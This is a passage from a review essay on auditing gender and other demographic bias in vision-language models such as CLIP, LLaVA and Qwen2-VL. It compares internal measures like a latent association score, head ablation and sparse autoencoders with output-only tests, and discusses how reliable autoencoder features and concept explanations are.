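| Babysitter | 93% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Make-up artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

These figures show a one-sided default, but they are not error rates, because the pictures have no right answer. Every model answered "male" most of the time for every occupation in which women make up less than 30% of US workers. Make-up artist was the only occupation for which all four models mostly answered "female".

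An output-only test could have found all of this. To see what lay behind the answers, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS. They listed 21 female words, such as "mother", "wife" and "she", and 21 male ones. Each of the four models represents a picture as one vector per patch, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers used an existing technique, LatentLens, to convert a patch's vector at a given layer into the space of the model's word vectors. They then found the $k=20$ listed words closest to it and averaged their genders:

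$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_k}g_i$$

Here $t$ is the patch, $\ell$ is the layer, $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of closest words, and $g_i$ is 1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 14 of the 20 closest words are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches that lean most strongly in either direction.

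Both the middle layers and the answers leaned male for firefighters and construction workers, and female for nurses and make-up artists. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, among others, the middle layers leaned female while most of the answers were male, and no occupation had middle layers that leaned male with mostly female answers.

The mismatch is clear for hairdressers but marginal for preschool teachers. Across the four models, only 53% of answers for preschool teachers were "male", and both Qwen models mostly answered "female". The pooled figure for nurses was 43%, so a ten-point difference put the two occupations in different categories.

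The score also followed a consistent pattern across layers. Male associations stayed strong or grew stronger towards the output, while female associations usually peaked in the middle or later layers and then weakened. Nurses and make-up artists still had female associations at the last layer, but those for florists and similar occupations fell sharply, and some ended up slightly male. In LLaVA the decline was milder, with female associations shrinking towards zero.

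The decline may occur because developers train models to avoid statements about gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested this on a version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to follow instructions, and found a weaker form of the same pattern. The decline therefore seems to begin in the original training. It also seems specific to pictures, because when they gave Qwen2-VL only the name of a female-dominated occupation, the female association grew towards the output.

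*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for text models.

A longer answer can reveal some of these associations without internal access. Qwen2-VL's one-word guess about a florist did not show any association between the job and women. When the researchers asked it to explain its guess, it wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women", added that the occupation is not gender-specific, and guessed "male".

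### Checks on the score

Several checks suggest that the score responds to gender. It was close to zero for ten scenes without people. In a kitchen scene, adding a man produced a male lean in the patches that showed him, and adding a woman produced a female lean. When the researchers shuffled the gender labels on the word list, the signal shrank by 98%. Using the 10 or 50 closest words instead changed the results by less than 15%.

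Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the score with the linear probe they had trained on pictures of people with visible gender. On the ambiguous pictures, the two measures correlated at 0.52, so they shared about 27% of their variation. The p-value of 0.003 implies that this comparison used only about 30 pictures. The researchers expected a moderate correlation because the probe had learned from obvious cues that the ambiguous pictures lack. The result is evidence that the two methods share some signal, but they would often disagree about a particular picture.

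Generated pictures could also have peculiarities that photographs lack. For construction workers, the scores for real photographs changed from layer to layer much as they did for generated pictures (a correlation of 0.90). For nurses the correlation was 0.64, which could be chance (p = 0.12). Each comparison used only ten pictures per condition, and the "nurse" photographs included doctors.

Giving construction workers a pink hat roughly halved their male score, and changing nurses' scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled their female score. The researchers attribute this to the cultural link between pink and femininity. Such a signal can fairly be called a "female association", but it doesn't mean that the model has identified the worker as a woman.

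### Changing the activations

A model could contain a female association without using it to answer. To test this, Marin-Llobet and colleagues subtracted the average vector for male words from the average for female words and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a gender direction $d$. They then removed that direction from every image vector $h$ at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, where the female association was strongest:

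$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

The share of female answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. It stayed at 0% for firefighters. Each occupation had only 20 pictures, so the change amounts to two pictures for librarians and three for pilots. The result for nurses is stronger, at seven pictures.

The opposite test had a better control. The researchers added a female direction to the middle layers for three occupations with a female lean but mostly male answers. The share of female answers rose from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL and reached about 97% in LLaVA. As a control, adding a random vector of the same length changed the share by only a few percentage points. This is good evidence that the models use gender information in the middle layers when they answer. However, the researchers took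 this second direction from pictures of visibly female and visibly male people, so someone again had to judge gender by appearance.

The interventions do not show why the female association disappears. Adding the female direction in the late layers left the answers unchanged. Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that activations are several times larger there, so the same addition has proportionally less effect. The model may also have already extracted the relevant information from the image by then, in which case the late decline in the score doesn't produce the male answers. The researchers leave the cause open and haven't tested how much the results depend on the LatentLens conversion.

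### The word list and the "ambiguous" pictures

LALS needs no labelled photographs, but it still depends on people's judgements about gender. Its word list has only a male end and a female end, so every patch gets a score somewhere between the two. The score cannot show whether a patch's vector is close to the word "non-binary".

The words also have meanings besides gender. The female list includes "mother" and "pregnant", so a picture of childcare may lie close to the female words because mothers often look after children, regardless of what the model has inferred about the worker's gender. The researchers repeated the analysis using only first names, which have less to do with childcare, but the paper gives no separate figures for that version.

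Labels also affected how the researchers calculated the score. They justified averaging over the top 5% of patches by showing that this predicted gender best in pictures where it was visible. The main findings held for any share between 3% and 15%, so the choice of 5% probably matters little.

The human check on the pictures could matter more. The annotator who discarded pictures with visible signs of gender had to decide what counted as a sign. If the annotator treated long hair and make-up as signs of a woman but short hair and plain trousers as neutral, the people in the remaining pictures would look more male on average than those in the full set, and a model that answers "male" may be responding to that. The researchers could test this by having several annotators rate each picture on a scale from male to female, then repeating the analysis on the pictures rated near the middle.

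### Locating the cause of a known bias

An output-only test had already shown that CLIP recognises male doctors more often than female ones. Yasser and colleagues wanted to know which part of the model was responsible. Their method works because CLIP's final image vector is a sum:

$$M(I)=\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}(I)+r(I)$$

Here $c_{l,h}(I)$ is the contribution of attention head $h$ in layer $l$ for image $I$, and $r(I)$ is everything else. The researchers averaged each head's contributions over all images of an occupation and compared the averages with phrases about gender, age and occupations. They selected heads that matched one demographic group clearly better than the next-best group and also had some connection with the occupation.

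They measured bias with Cramér's V. For each occupation, they compared the observed number of people $O$ in each combination of gender and predicted occupation with the number $E$ expected if gender made no difference:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

This is the version for two genders, where $N$ is the number of people. Sorting the predictions for the 359 doctors into "doctor", "nurse" and everything else gives a $\chi^2$ of about 56 and a $V$ of about 0.39. Yasser and colleagues obtained a $V$ of 0.399 using all 42 possible predictions.

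Ablating the four selected heads lowered this to 0.212 and reduced the share of female doctors that CLIP labelled as nurses from 78.2% to 55.3%. Ablating only the head in the last layer raised the share of female doctors that CLIP recognised from 13.4% to 26.3%, compared with 29.6% when all four heads were ablated. Ablating one of the other three heads by itself did not change this share.

The same last-layer head affected other occupations. CLIP labelled 38.6% of female craftspeople as sellers, compared with 14.2% of male ones. Ablating all four heads reduced the figure for women to 31.0%, and again the last-layer head accounted for most of the change. An output-only test could have shown that CLIP makes both mistakes, but not that they share a cause.

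The ablation removed some errors and redistributed others. CLIP's accuracy rose for 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias and fell for seven, including nurses. Before the ablation, CLIP recognised 41.5% of male craftspeople and 31.6% of female ones. Afterwards the figures were 38.6% and 41.1%, a small advantage for women. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend ablation for diagnosis but not for repair.

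The overall fall in $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 is harder to interpret than the results for individual occupations. The paper describes the overall figure as an average over the significantly biased occupations, but that can't be right. The fifth most biased occupation scored only 0.255, so the average of all 19 could be at most about 0.28. The researchers may instead have pooled all the pictures. In that case, part of the 0.381 would arise because some occupations in FACET have more men than others, and even a model that made no errors would score above zero. The random heads still provide a fair comparison, because they left the same figure at 0.381.

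The method did not locate age bias. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young security guards but only 44.8% of older ones. Ablating three "age" heads left the figure for older guards unchanged and raised $V$ for guards from 0.238 to 0.247. Overall, ablating these heads lowered $V$ for age from 0.224 to 0.222, while ablating random heads raised it to 0.226. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads age information over many components, though they acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding it. The labels may also be a reason, since FACET's annotators left the age of about a fifth of people unknown and only 29 of the guards were labelled "older".

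The "age" heads also reduced gender bias by 0.015, close to the 0.019 for the "gender" heads, mostly because both sets included the influential last-layer head. The experiment found a component that affects how CLIP classifies women, but "gender head" describes only part of what it does.

An internal measurement can also misidentify which layers most affect bias. Zhao and colleagues asked models questions such as "Is there a male doctor in the photo?", then asked again with the gender swapped. They measured each layer's effect on the answer by partly replacing its activations for one question with those for the other. In one LLaVA model, weakening the layer with the second-largest effect changed the bias score by only 0.003. Weakening layers in the image encoder changed the score by 0.16 to 0.18, even though those layers had smaller effects on the answer.

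The researchers warn that weakening the image encoder may have damaged the model's vision and made it answer "no" more often, which would also change the score. They compared only six layers, so the weak correlation they found between the two tests (0.33) is consistent with either no relationship or a strong one. An auditor would need to test each proposed repair separately, as Yasser and colleagues did.

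### Predicting behaviour in new settings

The strongest apparent evidence that internal measurements predict behaviour comes from *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, in which Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested two CLIP models and BLIP-2, a related model. In one experiment they compared each face's vector $w$ with 25 pleasant words $A$ and 25 unpleasant words $B$, each placed in short neutral sentences:

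$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

A positive $d$ means that the face lies closer to the pleasant words. The researchers then took about 20,000 sentences, such as "This is the word happy", retrieved the 500 closest to each face, and averaged human ratings of how pleasant the words were. They made similar comparisons for images and texts about six groups, such as Black women and white men. Across 114 analyses, the average rank correlation between the internal measure and the retrieval results was 0.83.

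The face photographs came from the Chicago Face Database. The researchers chose it over FairFace partly because its participants described themselves, so the groups did not depend on annotators' guesses.

The high correlation is not very surprising, because CLIP retrieves sentences by their cosine similarity to the face, and the internal measure uses the same kind of similarity. The two measures will usually agree unless the 50 chosen words are unrepresentative. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't trivial because it varies between groups. In BLIP-2, for example, one correlation was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men. This variation shows that the internal measure is a better guide for some groups than for others, but not that it works in a new setting.

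A fairer test would measure a model's associations, train it further for another task, and then examine its behaviour. Ghate and colleagues cite an earlier study that did this with vision-language models and found no consistent relationship between the associations and the later behaviour. The relationship also varies between text models. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between internal and expressed gender stereotypes in LLaMA-2-Chat and a weaker match in BERT, an older model.

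Even a different question can change the internal result. In InstructBLIP, another open model, Zhao and colleagues found that the language layers had the largest effect on answers when the question named an occupation, and the image layers had the largest effect when it did not. An auditor who tested only one kind of question would have been wrong about which layers had the largest effect for the other kind.

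Image-search and hiring tools can reuse a model's internal vectors without asking it for an answer, so a hidden association could affect them directly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested this prediction by searching a small set of photographs for those closest to each ambiguous picture. For florists and preschool teachers, about 70 to 80% of the closest photographs showed women, while for construction workers almost none did. This fits the internal scores better than the models' answers. But the photographs of women showed indoor service work and those of men showed outdoor physical work, so the search may have matched the scenes rather than gender. The researchers call the result preliminary and draw no conclusion about real systems.

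### The case for output-only tests

An output-only test measures the results that affect people. If a search tool returns mostly men for "doctor", users are affected whatever the model's middle layers contain. An internal association that never influences an output may harm nobody. Even when a search or hiring tool reuses the model's internal vectors, an auditor can test it from outside by examining its results.

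*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to send a system inputs of their choice and record its outputs. The results are clearly evidence about the system being tested. An auditor can use the same test on different models, repeat it after an update, and run it before release, usually at lower cost than an internal study. The company doesn't have to reveal its software or data.

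These advantages matter for legal audits. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year afterwards. An audit that depended on one model's attention heads would need redesigning whenever the employer changed its software.

Output-only tests can give misleading results when models refuse to answer. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 49–97% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none to 81–100%. Some open models had similar rates.

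These rates include replies such as "Unsure", which are sometimes correct. The questions in SBBench, one of the benchmarks, cannot be answered from the pictures, so a high rate there may be a sign of good behaviour. But such replies leave the auditor with little to compare between groups. *Silenced Biases*, a paper on language models, argues that counting refusals as fair creates a false sense of fairness, because safety training can hide unfair preferences that remain inside the model.

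### Asking about something else

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by asking about something other than the person in the picture. They attach a face from FairFace with a note such as "I've attached my photo" and ask for a short story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term, or the answer to an exam question. These tasks don't require the model to judge the user's gender or race, and none of the five models in their refusal test refused.

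The researchers then compare the answers given to different groups. For a particular job in the stories, let $P(a)$ be group $a$'s share of the stories in which the job appears, and let $n$ be the number of groups. The bias score is

$$S=\frac{\tfrac12\sum_a\left|P(a)-\tfrac1n\right|}{1-\tfrac1n}$$

If 60 engineers appear in stories for users labelled male and 40 in stories for users labelled female, the score is 0.2, or 20 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The researchers average such scores over jobs, levels of education, personality traits and other attributes. They exclude the character's own gender and race, because a model may reasonably match those to the user.

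All 20 models scored above zero. In the stories, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race, while the open models scored between 21 and 48 for gender. GPT-4o tended to write about mechanics for male users and nurses for female users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more technical explanations of physics terms to users labelled White than to users in the other racial groups.

The examples are persuasive, but the scores should be compared with what chance would produce. A job that appears in only ten stories will rarely split exactly five to five, so its score would average about 25 even if the model ignored the photographs. How much this raises the overall figures depends on how many rare jobs and traits the average includes. Shuffling the demographic labels and recalculating the scores would show the size of the effect.

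A model's bias in one task was also almost unrelated to its bias in another (correlations were between −0.11 and 0.21). An auditor who tests only outputs and finds little bias in exam answers therefore can't assume that the model's stories are equally fair.

The method improves on earlier output-only tests but still depends on FairFace's perceived labels. These labels suit a test of how a model responds to a user's looks, but they can't show how it treats people who identify differently from how they are labeled. The method also cannot replace tests of how models describe people in pictures, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied.

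### Benchmarks that do not need the picture

Some output-only tests fail for a simpler reason. *debiaSAE* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran several bias benchmarks with and without the pictures. If a benchmark measures how a model responds to people's appearance, the model should only be able to guess without the picture.

The test worked as intended on the portraits in UTKFace. When one version of LLaVA classified people's age, its F1 score, averaged over the age groups, rose from 8 without the pictures to 74 with them.

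In VLStereoSet, models choose between captions, some of which contain stereotypes. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped choices, and random guessing would score 33. Without the pictures, the models scored 50 to 60. Adding the pictures lowered the score by only 5 to 15 points, so much of the measured bias came from the captions alone.

On PATA, adding the pictures left the models' accuracy unchanged or lowered it. This is a problem for any question-answering test that uses PATA's captions, but less so for An and colleagues' test of DeBiasLens on CLIP, which ranked PATA's pictures and so could not work without them.

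A third benchmark, VisoGender, tests whether a model can choose the pronoun that fits a worker in a photograph. It was too easy for LLaVA, whose three versions were right in 96 to 99% of the pictures that showed one person. Sasse and colleagues made it harder by adding a false description of the person's gender to the question. The largest version's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 80.2%, and most of the models made more mistakes about women than about men.

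The harder test revealed a weakness that the original missed, without any access to the models' activations. But the paper's gender gaps need checking. It reports a 42-point gap for a version of LLaVA that was right 93% of the time, and those figures can't both be correct if the test contains about as many women as men.

Bad benchmarks affect internal audits too, because auditors use them to judge whether changing a feature helped. In PaliGemma 2, an open Google model, Sasse and colleagues adjusted 12 sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions mentioned fairness or gender equity. In the best case, accuracy on the VisoGender benchmark rose from 54.6% to 70.9%.

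The same unit gave most of the best results, but sometimes when the researchers increased it and sometimes when they decreased it. If the unit represented gender equity, we would expect the best results to come from changing it in a consistent direction. The researchers also reported the best of many settings on each test and did not compare the chosen units with random ones, so the results are weak evidence that they had found a cause of bias.

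### Access to model weights

Many internal audits require access that outside auditors often don't have. To calculate LALS, an auditor needs the model's activations and word vectors. To ablate a head, the auditor must also change activations while the model runs. Developers of open models publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough computing power can do both. Users of a closed model usually see only its answers.

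Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs. With access to weights and activations, they can search more effectively for inputs that make the model fail, study how it works, and train it further to see what emerges. The paper also recommends access to information about how developers built and tested the model. For a demographic audit, these records could show where the training images came from and who labelled them, which auditors cannot learn from the weights alone.

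Cen and Alur accept that output-only tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because an auditor who has to examine many systems cannot design a separate study of each one's internal workings. They also point to its risks for trade secrets, privacy and security. Auditors could instead have partial access, such as seeing the probability of each answer as well as the answer itself.

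The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. An auditor checking whether a hiring tool treats women and men equally mainly needs the tool's outputs. If the developer claims to have removed gender bias from the model itself, outputs alone can't confirm that, and the results of Marin-Llobet and colleagues are a good reason to ask for activations. The evidence for access to a model's internals is stronger for checking particular claims about the model than for routine fairness tests.

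The lack of access also limits what researchers know so far. None of the internal studies here covers a closed model:

| Study | Type of test | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Internal and output | Four open question-answering models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Yasser and colleagues | Internal and output | One CLIP model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Internal and output | Eight open question-answering models with 7 to 13 billion parameters |
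| Ghate and colleagues | Internal and output | Two CLIP models and BLIP-2 |
| Hirota and colleagues | Output only | 16 open models and four closed ones, including GPT-5 |
| Sasse and colleagues | Mostly output | Two CLIP models, three versions of LLaVA, two of PaliGemma 2, and Gemini 1.5 Flash |

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) made the broadest internal comparison, applying association tests to 131 CLIP models. The evidence for question-answering models is much narrower, and newer models have replaced the closed ones tested in the output-only studies. These studies do not show whether the most widely used systems also combine female internal associations with male answers.

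## How far can the internal measurements themselves be trusted?

An auditor with full access to a model still depends on the tool used to measure its internal features, so reliability and validity matter as much for those features as for the demographic labels. Better labels will not help if one autoencoder finds a "female" unit but a second, trained on the same activations, has no matching unit, or if the unit plays no part in the model's output.

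### Do the same units return in a second training run?

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, so repeating it from a new starting point, or seed, is rather like asking a second annotator. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 units, and those trained from different seeds shared only 30% of them.

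Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each unit returns. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on the same activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They then took the units of one autoencoder and looked for each of them in the other 95. A unit counted as present if some unit in the other autoencoder had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. If unit $i$ was present in $X_i$ of the others, its reappearance rate is

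$$\hat{p}_i=\frac{X_i}{95}$$

About 52% of the units had a rate of at least 95%, and about 10% had a rate of at most 5%. Longer training helped but did not stabilize every unit, and about 8% were still this unstable after ten billion tokens (pieces of text).

Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. With the older sparsity penalty, 81% of the units were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the autoencoder captured 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. In the TopK design, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% as the number of active units rose from 32 to 80. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much steeper fall, from about 64% with 64 active units to 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Zaigrajew and colleagues' CLIP autoencoder also reconstructed activations better with 256 active units than with 64. If CLIP behaves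 like these models, an auditor who chooses the version with better reconstruction may get units that training with another seed would not reproduce.

Removing a single unstable unit usually has little effect on GPT-2's predictions, but together these units occupy a region of activation space that stays much the same from run to run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can divide such a region in several equally good ways, and that the seed determines which one it learns. If so, an auditor might get a more repeatable result from a group of related units than from any single one.

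Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, however. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly in SigLIP and in DINOv2, an image model trained without text. For each of three set-ups, Li trained five autoencoders, paired each sampled unit with its closest match in every other autoencoder, and ablated the two separately. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output after ablating the first unit and $\delta'$ the change after ablating its match, the error is

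$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same way but only half as much would just pass.

| Set-up | Pairs that pass | Units that pass with all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 units | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 units | 41% | 33% |
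| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 units | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second autoencoder with one whose directions stayed random, so the passes are not due to chance. But 208 of the 512 pairs in layer 6 with closely matched weights still failed.

These autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 everyday photographs, and longer training on more images might make them more consistent. The units had no demographic names, so the figures don't show how often a "female" unit would reappear after retraining. An auditor could find out by training a few more autoencoders and repeating Li's test on that unit. The auditor could also use the method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which gives more consistent results across seeds and predicts labels about as well as the strongest autoencoders.

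### Larger autoencoders and unfamiliar images

The number of units also affects what an auditor finds. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 units on CLIP's image vectors. They matched the units to human labels for birds, such as "striped belly", allowing up to three units per label. They then used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird while keeping everything else the same.

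The score is $\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$. The first term is the average change in the units matched to the new attribute, where a unit counts as 1 if it switches on and −1 if it switches off. The second term is the same average for the old attribute. If the "striped" units switch on in 60% of the edited pictures and the "solid" units switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5), or 1.1.

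For TopK autoencoders, adding units improved the match with the labels up to a size of 2,048, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger autoencoder has more candidate units, so more of them will fit the labels without responding to the attribute itself. An auditor who picks the best-fitting "female" unit from many thousands risks picking one of these. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes and note that poor annotations make both measures unreliable.

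An autoencoder can also work less well on images unlike those it was trained on. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that a well-fitted set of units must meet. Real autoencoders met these conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on datasets less like that data. An auditor may therefore need to recheck an autoencoder trained on FairFace's cropped faces before using it on street scenes.

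### One object, several units

Many vision autoencoders process each patch of an image separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (October 2026) show in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this builds in the false assumption that patches are independent. Shuffling a photograph's patches, together with their activations, would leave the training loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't reward using the same unit for neighbouring patches, although they often show the same object. One object can be split between several units, and the unit that nominally represents it may be inactive on parts of it.

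Mencattini and colleagues changed the loss to encourage agreement between neighbours, while leaving some units free to capture local detail. The new loss improved recovery of known concepts in synthetic data in 288 of 300 settings. They also tested it on DINOv2, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. For each type of object, they compared the best unit's F1 score with that of a linear probe. In the TopK design, the best unit reached on average 57.5% of the probe's score with the ordinary loss and 65.4% with the new one. The autoencoder trained with the new loss reconstructed the activations less accurately, mainly in fine detail.

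The study did not test faces, but the same problem could affect a search for gender, which Vitry and colleagues think is spread over the whole face. An auditor who ablated only one fragment would then underestimate how much the model relies on gender. DeBiasLens avoids this problem in CLIP because its autoencoder there receives one vector for the whole image.

### Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

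A unit could return in every run and still be irrelevant to the model's output. Suppose that a model decides how much a person looks like a nurse using three numbers in its activations: $u$ for a uniform, $l$ for long hair and $e$ for earrings. Each is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The nurse score is

$$s=2u+l$$

If 85% of the people labelled female and 5% of those labelled male wear earrings, and the two groups are the same size, a probe that reads only the earring feature $e$ predicts the labels correctly 90% of the time. $e$ would then look like a good "female" feature, even though the model ignores it when scoring nurses.

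Ablation reveals the difference. Setting $e$ to 0 changes nobody's score, while setting $l$ to 0 lowers the score of every long-haired person by 1. In steering, the auditor strengthens a feature instead. Setting $l$ to 1 for a short-haired person raises the score by 1.

Both tests can mislead. If the formula were $s=2u+\max(l,e)$, removing either long hair or earrings from someone who has both would not change the score, because the other would keep the maximum the same. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Steering can instead overstate a feature's influence. Setting $l$ to 10 would raise the score by 10 in the original formula, but no photograph produces that value, so the result is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary pictures.

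Even a precise edit doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders for language models with versions that could learn very little. In one version, each unit's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. One test was to edit a model so that it placed Paris in Japan but still answered that people there speak French. The restricted version did about as well as the ordinary one (0.73 compared with 0.72). It also scored close to the ordinary one when another model was used to judge whether the units had clear meanings (0.87 compared with 0.90).

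The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still high for random directions. The editing test trains a mask to choose which units to change, and with more than 70,000 units available, a good choice can make up for poor units. Audits that use labels to select units from a large autoencoder have a similar advantage, so they also need a random baseline.

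### Do explanations predict what the model does?

If an explanation names the concepts behind a decision and how much each one matters, a reader should be able to work out the decision from it. Kumar and Ahuja turned this idea into a test at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2026. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, they multiply the strength $c_k$ of each concept in an image by its stated importance $\alpha_{ik}$ for category $i$, and add up the results:

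$$\hat{y}_i=\sum_k\alpha_{ik}\,c_k$$

They then compare these predicted scores with the model's real scores for every category.

To check the test, they gave it a perfect explanation, one with random importances, and one with both random importances and random concepts. Its error rose as expected. An older measure gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it never used the importances. A version of another measure rated the fully random explanation much higher than the perfect one: top predictions matched the model's 97.6% of the time for the random explanation and 9.0% for the perfect one. That measure trains a small network to interpret the concepts, and the network can learn to match the model's predictions even when the explanation doesn't account for them.

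Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, allowing each five concepts per output, and concluded that none was faithful. Sparse autoencoders did best on photographs of objects. Their explanations predicted the model's first choice 99.2% of the time, but put about 20% of the probability on the wrong categories. For a model that estimates age from UTKFace portraits, the explanations were off by 3.7 years on average.

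For a model that predicts CelebA's attributes, the autoencoder explanations were right about 81.9% of the attributes. Many of those attributes are rare, so always answering "no" would also be right most of the time. A method called MCD scored 96.6%, but it includes a remainder that users cannot interpret. The test allows only five concepts per output, which is a tight limit, and works only on a model's final layer, so it doesn't show that a larger set of units, or units in earlier layers, would be equally unfaithful.

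Kumar and Ahuja also criticise tests that delete concepts and measure how much worse the output gets. Setting a unit to zero may not remove its concept cleanly, and it can produce activations that no real image would cause. The model's behaviour is then weak evidence of how it normally works. The criticism applies to DeBiasLens, and probably to a lesser degree to Yasser and colleagues' averaging of heads, which should keep the activations closer to normal.

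Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used deletion but also found a way to check a result without it. They trained an autoencoder with 30,000 units on CLIP's last layer and estimated how much each unit contributes to the match $y$ between an image and a text. If $a_j$ is the activity of unit $j$, the estimate is

$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The second factor is how quickly the match would change if the unit became slightly more active. If the match wouldn't change, even a very active unit contributes nothing, as with the earrings in the example.

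Dreyer and colleagues switched off units in order of their estimated contribution and tracked the match score. The area under the curve was about 17, compared with about 25 when the order was random. A lower area means that the ranking placed the important units earlier.

The researchers then examined a classifier built on a medical version of CLIP that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin lesions. One influential unit responded to a red hue and counted as evidence against melanoma. To test this, the researchers made the photographs redder. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier to rely less on that unit, extra redness lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points. Because the researchers changed the pictures themselves, this evidence doesn't depend on deleting anything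 inside the model.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

An auditor could avoid many of these problems by fitting a linear probe or a concept vector, so the autoencoder has to offer something they don't. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful comparison. It removes gender information from CLIP with an autoencoder method called Select-and-Project and compares the result with that of a concept vector.

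The method selects 16 units whose activity differs most between pictures labelled male and female. It then trains a classifier to predict gender from those units, which gives each unit $j$ a weight $w_j$. If $e_j$ is the direction that activates the unit, the method combines the directions into one gender axis and removes that axis from every image vector $x$:

$$v=\sum_j w_j e_j,\qquad x'=x-\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

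The weights matter because a "male" unit may represent "human and male", and a "female" unit "human and female". Removing both would also remove information about people in general, such as their hair. Subtracting one from the other would cancel the human part and leave the difference between male and female.

The table shows the results on CelebA. KL divergence measures how much the gender shares in the top 500 search results differ from those in the whole collection, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows how well CLIP recognises hair colour in the group where it does worst, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

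| Method | KL divergence | Max Skew | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Concept vector removed | 0.146 | 0.288 | 0.754 |
| Output of the 16 units subtracted | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |

Select-and-Project beat the concept vector on both measures of bias and left hair recognition almost unchanged. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that restricting the axis to 16 relevant units keeps it from picking up accidental patterns in the labelled pictures. Their claim of a 3.2-fold improvement over ordinary autoencoder methods is weaker, because it comes from a comparison with subtracting units selected by a linear probe, which raised the divergence to 0.260, well above that of the original CLIP. Subtracting the 16 units in the table reduced bias further than Select-and-Project did, but it nearly destroyed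 hair recognition.

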